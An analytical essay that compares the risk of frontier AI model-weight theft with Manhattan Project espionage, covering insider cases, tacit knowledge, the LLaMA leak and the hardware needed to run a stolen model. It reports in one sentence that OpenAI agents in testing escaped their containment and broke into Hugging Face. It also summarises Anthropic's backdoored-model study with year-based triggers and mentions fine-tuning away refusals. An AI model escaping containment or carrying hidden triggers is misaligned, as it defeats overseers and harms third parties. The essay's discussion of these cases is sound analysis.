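RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts for the study, including national security officials and security staff from AI companies. The study's ratings of what each kind of attacker could do are rounded averages of the experts' opinions, which sometimes differed sharply. Nobody has measured these abilities by counting successful and failed attacks.

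The top level is plausible. Brundage cites a reported cost of around a billion dollars for Stuxnet, the cyberattack that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and he expected that training runs would soon cost more. A state willing to spend a billion dollars to damage a rival's enrichment plant might well spend as much to get a model that cost several billion to develop.

The leading companies are well short of this level. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It relied on two unnamed people for the ratings, and Reuters could not verify the report independently, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect their models, told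 the Financial Times that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

Anthropic had already admitted part of this in an August 2026 risk report. It said its protections were not enough against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods, and that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the level required. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses, so this is better evidence than the anonymous ratings. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, OpenAI told the Financial Times that security is one of its main priorities and that it has many layers of protection, some of which use AI.

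SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. If the ratings are right, neither company can be sure of stopping even an ordinary dishonest employee, let alone one backed by a foreign intelligence service.

Rosen says that going further would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow the development of new models. RAND assumes that commercial models have to stay available online, which limits how far a company can isolate them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should be required to. A requirement would at least help keep companies from falling behind their rivals because they spent more on security.

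The report came out two days after the US National Security Agency warned that discoveries by leading AI companies threatened some of the encryption that protects banking, communications and government secrets. Officials added that the danger was not immediate or widespread. A model that can find weaknesses in encryption is worth more to a foreign state than one that can't. But the discovery itself might be a few pages of mathematics, which an employee could remember and pass on, as Hall did with implosion. A cap on outgoing traffic wouldn't prevent that.

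### What people are known to have taken

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets for the benefit of China. He took documents, not model weights.

The second case concerns OpenAI, and no court has yet decided it. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, and Alfozan was not authorized to attend them, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

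Prosecutors have since said they found hundreds of audio files on his computer. Dozens were of meetings or conversations at OpenAI during September, and many included discussions of "what may be trade secrets", according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). Prosecutors also say he was often in touch with people connected to the Saudi government. NDTV reports that these contacts included a member of the royal family who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia.

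Alfozan's lawyers deny that he has any special or covert ties to the Saudi government. Prosecutors pointed out that a Saudi military official had booked flights out of the United States for Alfozan's wife and baby son. The lawyers replied that the official was her brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem, according to *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, ITHome's Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal coverage. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

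The indictment charges him with intercepting conversations, not with stealing trade secrets or with economic espionage (stealing trade secrets for a foreign government), though headlines have called him an alleged spy. On 24 November a judge granted him bail of $1 million, citing a lack of evidence that he was spying for Saudi Arabia, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors asked the court to reverse that decision, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

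If the allegations are true, Alfozan was after secrets he could learn in conversation, without access to any sensitive computer system. A listener at meetings like these would have learned what OpenAI was planning and perhaps which research was going well, but that information would not have given anyone a working model. Fuchs gave Moscow similar information when he reported how fast the United States was making plutonium.

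Outsiders have also reached the companies' internal discussions. In 2023 someone broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, NDTV reports. OpenAI says the intruder saw only channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service, that were open to the whole company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, had written a memo about the risk that China could infiltrate the company, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after the break-in.

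In July 2026 a security firm called Hacktron AI got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and then into some internal systems, including the main code repository. Its researchers used an Anthropic model to help, and told OpenAI what they had found. In October another firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had reached Slack channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic mentions only business contacts and basic account records in its description of what the firm accessed.

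There appears to be no public record of anyone stealing the weights of a closed frontier model. RAND counted leaks of Meta and Mistral models, but both companies had already given copies to selected outsiders. The reporting on Ding, Alfozan and the break-ins includes no allegation that anyone took weights, and the Financial Times reported on how well the companies could resist an attack, not on a successful one.

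This fits Brundage's view that weights are easier to guard than ideas, but it is weak evidence because a recent theft might not be public yet. He points out that a company might be hacked without the public ever finding out. A state that had stolen a model would also want to keep quiet so that the company did not fix the security flaw it had used. The atomic spies also took years to come to light. Fuchs gave Moscow the implosion design in 1945 and did not confess until 1950, and historians needed 74 years to confirm that Seborer was a spy.

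### Vetting

The Army ran the Manhattan Project in wartime and could check its staff more thoroughly than any company can. Investigators checked people's backgrounds before letting them see secret work. At Los Alamos, the Army also read residents' mail and restricted their travel. It worried about Communists as well as Germans, and removed some scientists it suspected.

Even so, it missed all four known spies at Los Alamos. Greenglass had belonged to a Communist youth organisation before the war. The Americans accepted Britain's word that Fuchs was reliable, although he had been an active Communist in Germany.

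Very few people spied, however. About 125,000 people worked on the project at its peak, and historians have identified perhaps a dozen who passed secrets to the Soviet Union, or about 0.01 per cent. Even if nine in ten spies were never discovered, the share would still be under 0.1 per cent. The rate was higher at Los Alamos, which had four known spies among a few thousand staff, or roughly 0.1 per cent.

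A company can use these rates to estimate how much it gains by limiting access. Suppose it employs 5,000 people. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being a spy, independently of the others, the chance that the company has at least one is over 99 per cent. If only 50 of them can read the weights, the chance that those 50 include a spy is about 5 per cent. At the lower rate of one in 10,000, the chances fall to 39 per cent and 0.5 per cent.

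The real risk is higher than 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent, because a foreign intelligence service would target those 50 people and not pick employees at random. But a company can watch 50 people much more closely than 5,000. The larger numbers apply to ideas that most of the research staff know, and a company of any size should probably assume that some of those ideas will get out.

AI companies could vet their staff more strictly, but Brundage thinks requiring government security clearances for everyone would be unworkable because so many of the people they rely on are not US citizens. The Manhattan Project relied on refugees from Europe, including Enrico Fermi, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, and cleared them for some of its most secret work. It could do this partly because of the war, and because its scientists could not leave for a better offer from a competitor. By contrast, Brundage says,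 employees at AI companies get annoyed even when asked to use a company phone.

Secrecy also hinders research. General Groves wanted each scientist to know only what his own job required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, believed people would solve problems faster if they could discuss them, and got Groves to accept a regular colloquium where scientific staff heard about each other's work. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open research culture for similar reasons, and because it helps them recruit. According to the Reuters report, some OpenAI employees are increasingly worried about this openness as the models improve. In August 2026 the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving security.

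### Penalties

The law treated atomic spying far more harshly than it treats the theft of AI secrets. An American who passed defence secrets to a foreign country during the war could be sentenced to death, as the Rosenbergs were. Stealing a trade secret for a foreign government now carries up to fifteen years in prison per charge, and stealing one for commercial gain up to ten. The jury convicted Ding on seven charges of each kind. Alfozan faces a maximum of five years and a $250,000 fine, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*.

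The gap exists partly because the government owned and classified the bomb's secrets, while the weights of a commercial model are a company's private property. A modern Ted Hall who gave weights to a foreign government out of conviction would probably face the fifteen-year charge, even if the model could do more damage than anything Hall knew.

Harsher penalties probably would not have stopped the atomic spies. Fuchs and Hall both volunteered, and neither spied mainly for money. They were also right to think they might get away with it. Of the four known spies at Los Alamos, only Fuchs and Greenglass went to prison, and Fuchs served about nine years. Someone like Ding, whom prosecutors accused of trying to profit from Google's secrets, may be easier to deter than a person who thinks leaking is right.

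AI companies now also give some of their own models access to internal systems, and vetting and prison have no effect on software. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing some of its agents, they escaped an environment meant to contain them and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, though they weren't stealing weights for anybody. For agents like these, a company has to rely on limiting what they can reach and how much data can leave.

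## Know-how that documents do not carry

Whoever receives a leaked secret still has to make it work. Moscow had a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb by October 1945, but the Soviets did not test their copy until August 1949. They spent much of that time making plutonium and some of it learning skills that nobody had written down for them.

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to building a bomb. They distinguish it from explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and send to one another. Tacit knowledge, in the definition Carrigan quotes, "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". A child who watches other people ride bicycles learns that cycling is possible, but not how to ride.

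A document is much easier to copy than to write, but re-creating a skill may be as hard as acquiring it was the first time, unless the learner can work beside someone who has it. Skills also die out when nobody practises them. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if the world stopped designing nuclear weapons for two generations or so, it would partly have to reinvent them, even if it had kept all the drawings. They were writing about disarmament, and *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) builds on the same idea. If they are right, a spy who sends drawings gives the recipient only part of what it needs.

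### What the designers could not write down

The physicists who started the American project expected the design work to be easy. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to bother joining Los Alamos, because anyone with enough plutonium could put a bomb together. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, according to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996).

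Most of the extra people worked on engineering. The physicists had assumed they could buy the gun for a gun-type bomb from the Army or Navy, but no existing gun met their limits on speed, size and weight, so they had to design their own. They had to learn to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, and in 18 months they used more than 20,000 castings in test implosions and rejected many more. They had only tiny samples of plutonium, so they hired an entomologist and other biologists who knew how to handle such small amounts. Their early work on implosion was too mathematical, and they got most of their simple physical intuition from talking to Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on how fluids move.

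This shows that knowing the physics was not enough, but it doesn't quite show that the missing knowledge was tacit. Some of it may have been explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy, which a physicist could have looked up. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede this, and say that historians had not studied the project with their question in mind.

They therefore also interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories, mainly Los Alamos and Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, founded in 1952. By the late 1980s weapon designers were simulating explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines. Yet the designers said that the programs still left out major pieces of physics, and they called a prediction "pretty good" if the real explosion came within 25 per cent of it.

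Weapon designers had to judge when to trust the program's predictions, which they said they learned over years of working with older colleagues and comparing predictions with test results. A newcomer with a suitable background in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained, and the country had only about fifty good designers. One of them tried to write everything down in a classified textbook but couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic".

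The factories depended on similar skills. For one warhead, workers had to strip the oxide from a metal surface before bonding another metal to it, and the human eye was better than any instrument at spotting when the surface turned shiny and then slightly hazy. Designers also had to decide which nicks and scratches on parts mattered, and they handled 150 to 200 requests for these decisions a month for each type of weapon.

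The designers had a reason to stress their own judgement, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and the need for judgement was an argument against one. But the few who supported a ban also said that judgement mattered, and so did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. A bigger problem is that nearly all of them had worked on small, highly refined weapons, in which a slight error can ruin the explosion. A country building its first bomb can make it large and crude, so that small errors matter less. The interviews are therefore much better evidence about how a nuclear power keeps its arsenal working than about what a country with stolen secrets has to learn.

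### Programmes that had help

MacKenzie and Spinardi's other evidence is that later programmes took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though their scientists knew a bomb was possible and some programmes had detailed information about how to build one.

| Programme | Start | First test | Years | Help with the bomb's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No earlier bomb to learn from |
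| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description from Fuchs |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | Very little, some of it from shredded Soviet papers |

These dates don't prove much by themselves. Each country had to produce its own fissile material, so the table may mostly measure how long it took to build reactors and separation plants. The countries also differed in wealth and in how badly they wanted a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this and say nobody can use the dates to calculate how many months the design takes.

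More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and when an American law cut off cooperation in 1946, they wrote a manual from memory so that Britain could copy the Nagasaki bomb. Klaus Fuchs was especially helpful because his spying had given him an outstanding memory of the work and because, unlike his colleagues, he had taken papers out of the laboratory.

The British team could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but they did not know how to make all of them. None of them knew how to make a crucible that would not react with molten plutonium. Their explosive lenses shrank unevenly as they set, and the team filled the gaps with PVC tape. In 1944 British officials had planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By 1952 it had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of whom worked on the weapon. The bomb was not a copy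 of the American one, because the team thought it unsafe to take off with a fully assembled weapon and changed the design.

Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Britain and the Soviet Union both learned from Fuchs, but only Britain had Fuchs himself, while the Soviets had just his papers. If personal contact mattered most, Britain might have built its bomb faster, but it took a year longer. The comparison can't settle much, though, because Stalin gave his project everything it asked for, while British ministries were reluctant to release skilled staff to theirs.

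Pakistan is a better test because it may have received both a bomb design and fissile material. American officials said China gave it the design of a bomb that had already worked in a test, and Dennis cites press reports that China also supplied enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Pakistan reportedly still took several years to master implosion. One American official said a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". If these reports are right, a lack of fissile material did not hold up the implosion work. But the reports come from unnamed officials and journalists, and Pakistan has published little that would confirm them.

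Livermore had American fissile material and the legal right to read Los Alamos's documents, but its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, both failed. The first left the bomb's tower standing. Livermore did not have a successful test until March 1955. It had chosen to try a new material, uranium hydride, instead of copying a design that worked, so the failures are better evidence about the risks of novelty than about the value of documents. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell, every foreign programme succeeded in its first test. Those programmes were slow, but they were able to acquire the necessary skills.

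In the 1980s Iraq tried to make up for missing know-how by buying vacuum furnaces for casting uranium, a press suitable for making explosive lenses and high-speed cameras for studying implosion. Its designers produced at least five versions of a bomb, each better than the last, according to an American weapon designer who assessed them. By 1991, some fifteen years after the programme began, they had not yet tested a complete implosion system. Their planned core was so close to a chain reaction that one inspector said he wouldn't want to be nearby if it fell off a desk. The main weakness was a shortage of skilled people, which slowed both uranium enrichment and bomb design. Israel's bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981 and Iraq's failure to enrich uranium on the necessary scale also held the programme back.

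### Three physicists and a library

The best evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument comes from an experiment at Livermore. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only published sources. Neither had worked on weapons. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory called it the Nth Country Experiment, because American officials worried about which country, the "nth", would get the bomb next. The design had to be "credible", with an explosion large enough to matter militarily.

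They could have designed a gun-type uranium bomb much sooner, but chose plutonium and implosion because it was a more interesting problem and had more potential. By the end of 1965 they had a complete first design. They finished in April 1967 with a hypothetical test, after about three person-years of work, and believed their final design would work without a real test. James Frank, the Livermore weapon designer who edited the report, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that collects declassified documents, published an account of the experiment with the surviving records.

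Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that a lack of fissile material, not of scientific know-how, kept countries from getting the bomb. Not everyone accepts that the students' design was sound. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, found no sign in the experiment's heavily censored report that anyone but the physicists who designed the bomb expected it to perform as they predicted. Livermore's calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' figures, and its reviewers wrote that confidence in the expected yield seemed "unwarranted". Wellerstein has what he calls a hunch that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most, against roughly 15 at Hiroshima.

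The records published in 2025 weaken his case a little. In briefings after the experiment, Frank described it as a success, and a State Department notice from the time called the design "workable". Neither gives a yield, and both summarize work whose details remain secret. The design would probably have exploded, though perhaps not with the force its designers expected.

Most of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument would hold even if the design were perfect, because the three physicists built nothing. They did not cast an explosive lens or melt any plutonium, and the British got stuck on jobs like these. According to Nautilus, the physicists described the tests they wanted in writing, and experienced bomb designers they never met worked out the results and sent them back. A real country would have had to learn to do those tests itself, so the laboratory was supplying some of the know-how that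 the experiment was meant to do without.

The physicists were also unusually good. Frank said that not just any three could have done it, and placed them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He thought that stolen blueprints could convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that transferring "knowledge and understanding" was much harder. A separate part of the report estimated that the reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. The experiment is fairly convincing evidence that by the 1960s a country did not need a spy to get a design, but it provides very little evidence about how long the country would then need to build the bomb.

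### Slower, but not impossible

Dennis, writing in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 2013, takes a position between the two. He thinks a country that lacks tacit knowledge will have more early failures, spend more and take longer, but will probably still get a bomb if it has a civilian nuclear industry and enough time and money. He considers the delay useful mainly because it gives other governments time to act.

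A mishap in Iran's uranium enrichment programme suggests how long it might take to fill a single gap in know-how. The programme had all the materials and plenty of written information, yet many of its centrifuges, which spin at up to 80,000 revolutions a minute, went off balance and destroyed themselves. Engineers eventually found that technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, and that traces of sweat and skin were enough to unbalance a machine. Carrigan thinks the programme probably lost weeks of work to this. A programme that has to find hundreds of such problems will lose years, although it can look for several at once.

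Governments can also acquire the knowledge through people. Carrigan finds that nearly every country that built a bomb sent some of its own scientists to learn in foreign laboratories and then brought them home. Few recruited foreigners for any important part of the work. Iran appears to have tried recruitment as well, since it brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about fast detonators.

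Dennis also points out that tacit knowledge does not stay tacit. In the 1980s, when biologists were learning to use the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, a laboratory often had one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built the technique into machines. Although the technicians' skill has not disappeared, a laboratory now buys a machine and trains its staff to use that instead.

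### Where the skill is in an AI model

Training a frontier model also takes much tacit skill. Engineers have to choose and mix the data, keep thousands of chips working together, and notice early when a run is going wrong. In 2022 Meta published a log of its training run for a model called OPT-175B. Over about two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart the run at least 35 times. When the model's errors began to climb, the engineers resumed from an earlier saved copy, making smaller adjustments to the weights. They had to judge how far back to go and how much to shrink the adjustments, much as the weapon designers had to judge when to trust their programs.

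The weights are the result of all this work, so a thief who copies them gets what the skill produced without needing the skill. A file of weights is like the DNA machine in this respect, but it is easier to reproduce because nobody has to manufacture each copy. Each new bomb, by contrast, depends on skilled work. Weapon designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that production bombs could differ from those made in the laboratory, because the people assembling them lacked the original team's knowledge and materials varied from batch to batch. A copied file is identical to the original in every bit. The thief can check this by calculating a short code from each file and comparing the two, since changing a single bit would change the code.

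### What running a model takes

Besides chips, the most basic thing a recipient needs to run the model is inference software, which spreads the weights over the chips and carries out the calculations in the right order. Anyone can download open-source programs that do this, such as vLLM and llama.cpp.

The software has to match the model. The sizes of the blocks of numbers in the file show much of the architecture, such as the number and width of the layers, but other settings may be stored elsewhere. The recipient also needs the tokenizer, the table that turns text into the numbers the model works on. The settings and the tokenizer are small enough that a thief who could reach the weights could probably take them too. Without the tokenizer, the model would produce nonsense. A wrong setting can be harder to notice, because the model may still write fluent text while making more mistakes.

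Large companies have put years of work into making it cheap to run models for millions of people at once. Open software offers many of the same methods, but a company's own version, fitted to its models and chips, may be considerably more efficient. That difference would matter to a thief who wanted to serve a whole government, but very little to one who wanted answers for a single laboratory.

To do long tasks, a model also needs tools to search for information, run programs and read files, and a program that feeds the results back to it so that it can choose the next step. Developers have published many such systems. A closed model may have been trained to use its maker's own tools, so it might work less well with others until the recipient adapted them.

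The recipient may want to adapt the model to a particular job, for example to work with the recipient's own documents or to stop refusing certain requests. This usually takes a short extra round of training on examples, called fine-tuning. It requires some skill, but it is far easier than training the model from scratch, and open-source software handles most of the work. A thief who took the model before the developer had trained it to follow instructions would have more to do.

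### What happened when LLaMA leaked

Meta's LLaMA is the best-documented case of outsiders obtaining weights that a company meant to restrict. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It published the code but gave the weights only to approved researchers. The weights leaked on 3 March. Manson's *LLaMA Timeline* reproduces a chronology from an internal Google memo. The memo's writer thought the effect on people working with open models "cannot be overstated", because suddenly anyone could experiment.

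Eight days after the leak, a user reported running the smallest LLaMA model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a playing card (Willison, 2023, *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*). He used llama.cpp with each weight stored in four bits, so the model's 7 billion weights took up about 3.5 gigabytes and fit into the machine's 4 gigabytes of memory. It took ten seconds per token, so a 100-word answer would have taken over twenty minutes. On 12 March another developer released a program that let people install LLaMA with two short commands. The next day someone had LLaMA running on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, and a day later someone else reached one second per token on an older phone.

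Mondaq's *LLaMA Drama* reports that others got the 65-billion-weight model to run on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, and the 13-billion-weight model to run on a laptop.

Adapting the model was quick as well. On 13 March, researchers at Stanford announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that they had trained to follow instructions using 52,000 examples. This cost less than $600, and they said Alpaca behaved similarly to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (Willison, 2023, *Monday, 13th March 2023*). The examples came from that OpenAI model, so Alpaca was partly a product of distillation. Meta was already offering LLaMA to academic researchers, so Stanford could have built Alpaca without the leak. The team did not release Alpaca's weights while it discussed the release with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, calls it ironic that careful researchers would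 follow Meta's rules while people with bad intentions used the leaked copy.

The Soviets took four years to turn Fuchs's description into a bomb, while amateurs got LLaMA running on their home hardware in about a week. But LLaMA was easy to run because it was small, its architecture was conventional, and Meta had published the code. A thief with a closed model many times larger would lack some of these advantages.

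### Large models

Published weights provide some evidence about larger models. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which has 671 billion weights, about ten times as many as the largest LLaMA. Within ten days Microsoft and Amazon were offering it to their customers. Four weeks after the release, the American company Perplexity published a version retrained to answer questions on which R1 followed Chinese government censorship. So outsiders could run a very large model in days and change its behaviour in weeks. These were experienced companies with plenty of chips, and DeepSeek had described R1's architecture in detail, so a weaker recipient with a less familiar model would probably take longer.

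Running a large model well proved harder than just getting it to run. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released its Kimi K2 model, with about a trillion weights, in July 2025. Other companies offered it too, and that autumn Moonshot compared their versions with its own. Some made many more errors when using tools, such as writing a request in a form the tool could not read. All the versions had the same weights, so the difference came from how each company ran them.

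This resembles the case of Iran's bare-handed technicians, because the official documents had not been enough to prevent the mistakes. But Moonshot could measure the problem with an automated test and publish it, and each company could then correct its software for every customer at once. A centrifuge plant that finds the same kind of fault has to rebuild the broken machines. Know-how for running models therefore seems to spread quickly once someone finds it, especially because much of it ends up in open software.

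A thief with a secret model could not ask its developer for help or compare results in public, and would have to find mistakes alone. That might take weeks, but probably not years for a state with competent engineers.

### Testing what was stolen

Beria's scientists spent years rechecking the spies' material, but the recipient of a stolen model could learn most of what it wanted to know within hours of getting it to run. It could ask the model questions whose answers it already knew, or run published tests of programming and mathematics. If the developer also sold access to the model, the recipient could ask both versions the same questions and compare the answers. A fake would be very hard to pass off, because a model that does well on new and difficult problems is valuable whatever its origin.

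A developer or an intelligence service could hide a flaw in a model by training it to behave well except in certain circumstances, then let a rival steal it. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic showed how this might work by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A recipient who did not know the triggers could test such a model for a long time without finding anything wrong.

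A second source would help only partly. If the recipient had copies of the weights from two separate thieves, it could compare them to find out whether somebody had altered one, but this would not reveal a flaw that the developer had trained into the original. A cautious state might therefore keep a stolen model away from its weapons and most important networks. It could still use the model for work its own people could check, such as writing software or finding weaknesses in other countries' systems.

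### Building the next one

Copying the American bomb was hard work, but it taught the Soviets how to make bombs. By 1949 they had trained the metalworkers and explosives engineers who built the copy, and in 1951 they tested a bomb of their own design with a larger yield. MacKenzie and Spinardi found a similar pattern with hydrogen bombs. Three of the four countries that followed the United States went from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans had.

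Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't gain the experience of training it. Running and fine-tuning the model teach some useful skills, but not how to choose the data for a new model or fix a failing training run on tens of thousands of chips, so the thief would have to steal again to keep up.

How much the missing know-how matters depends on the recipient. China already has companies that train large models, so its engineers have much of the tacit skill and could use a stolen model in their own work. They could study its answers, use it to produce training data for a new model, and compare its architecture with that of their own models. A government with no AI developers of its own would find the model useful but couldn't improve it much.

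A stolen model would supply some of the missing know-how if it could itself do AI research. Unlike a bomb, a sufficiently capable model could help build its successor by explaining why a training run had failed, writing the software for the next one and proposing experiments. The thief might still lack some of a research team's judgement, since much of it comes from running experiments and seeing what happens, which would require enough chips.

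## Uranium and plants compared with chips and power

A stolen model needs chips to run on, just as a stolen bomb design needed fissile material. For the Americans, the material cost much more than the design. By the end of 1945 they had spent about $1.89 billion on the Manhattan Project. About 63 per cent of that went to Oak Ridge, 21 per cent to Hanford, the site in Washington state where reactors made plutonium, and only 4 per cent to Los Alamos.

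Enriching uranium was expensive because a plant has to exploit the slight difference in mass between uranium-235 and uranium-238. The largest plant at Oak Ridge pumped uranium hexafluoride gas through barriers full of microscopic holes. Molecules containing uranium-235 have a mass of 349 units and the others have a mass of 352, so the lighter ones move slightly faster and pass through slightly more often. One pass through a perfect barrier multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by √(352/349), or about 1.0043. Natural uranium has one atom of uranium-235 for every 139 of uranium-238, while bomb-grade uranium has about nine for every one. Increasing the ratio that much, by a factor of about 1,250, takes at least 1,660 passes. Real barriers needed many more, and every stage needed pumps and coolers.

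Nobody knew in 1942 which method would work, so the Army built plants for several. One plant used huge magnets, and the Treasury lent the project more than 13,000 tons of silver for the coils because copper was scarce.

Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can separate the two. But a ton of uranium from Hanford's reactors yielded only about 250 grams of plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, which took about 25 tons of uranium to produce. Workers had to dissolve and process all of that uranium by remote control behind thick concrete.

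The cost of a job doesn't show how long it takes, because a factory costs more than a few hundred physicists even when it is the easier job. The uranium bomb is the clearest case where the supply of material determined when the bomb was ready. Los Alamos had the gun-type bomb ready except for its uranium by May 1945, then waited until July for Oak Ridge to produce enough. The plutonium bomb's design and material were ready at about the same time.

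### Buying up the ore

General Groves hoped that controlling uranium ore would keep other countries from reaching the stage of building factories. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy ore around the world. Its most important supplier was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, where some of the ore was more than half uranium oxide, compared with often well under one per cent elsewhere. By the end of 1945 the two governments thought they controlled about 97 per cent of the world's uranium output. American troops also removed about 1,100 tons of ore from a German salt works in April 1945, before Soviet forces took over the area.

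Groves's forecast that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years relied partly on these purchases. But the Trust had bought up the known rich ore, and a government willing to pay enough could mine poor ore or look for more. Stalin was willing, and he could use prisoners as miners. Soviet forces also took over the old mining districts of East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which soon supplied more uranium than the Soviet Union's own mines.

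In 1945 a Soviet search party that included Khariton had the luck to find more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany. Kurchatov later told him that this had let them start plutonium production about a year sooner, which is close to the lower estimates of how much time all the spies saved.

The purchases made uranium scarce for several years, and the stolen design helped the Soviets decide how to use what they had. The gun-type bomb dropped on Hiroshima used about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and the Soviets had no working enrichment plant that could supply it. But a reactor can run on natural uranium and turn some of it into plutonium. Fuchs and Hall had told Moscow that plutonium needed implosion and that implosion worked, so Soviet officials could put most of their scarce uranium into reactors without worrying that the plutonium would be useless in a bomb.

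The two Western defences, secrecy and buying up ore, were therefore less independent than they looked. The ore purchases were meant to work even if some secrets got out, but the loss of this secret made the ore shortage less of a constraint on the Soviets. Espionage was only part of the reason, because the Smyth Report had publicly disclosed that the Americans produced plutonium in reactors, and the Soviets were working on enrichment at the same time.

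### What set the date of the Soviet test

Kurchatov's first experimental reactor needed nearly 50 tons of uranium, and he started it in December 1946, as soon as he had collected and purified enough. The first production reactor, in the Urals, needed about 150 tons. It started in June 1948, and the Soviets tested their bomb 14 months later. At its full power of 100 megawatts, the reactor could make roughly 100 grams of plutonium a day, so the 6 kilograms for a bomb should have taken about two months. Breakdowns, cooling the fuel, extracting the plutonium and shaping it took up much of the rest.

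Gordin and Holloway disagree about the spies, but both stress how short of uranium the Soviet project was. Stalin could not have had a bomb in 1946, whatever secrets he obtained, because he lacked the ore and reactors. The time needed to get them very probably determined the date of the 1949 test, though designing the bomb without stolen secrets might have taken even longer.

### What a stolen model needs to run

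A thief could start using a stolen model with a single machine. The model's 1.05 trillion weights, at one byte each, take up 1,050 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, which would hold the model with 78 gigabytes left over.

The leftover memory limits how many tasks the server can work on at once. The tasks share one set of weights, but each one also needs memory for intermediate results on every token the model has read or written. In the published design of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, these results take up about 70 kilobytes per token. Suppose the software needs 28 of the spare gigabytes and each task involves 30,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. Each task then needs 2.1 gigabytes, so the server can handle about 24 at once, in effect running 24 copies of the model.

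Two servers can split one set of weights between them, which leaves 1,206 gigabytes of memory free, more than 15 times as much as a single server has left. The limit is then the speed of the chips.

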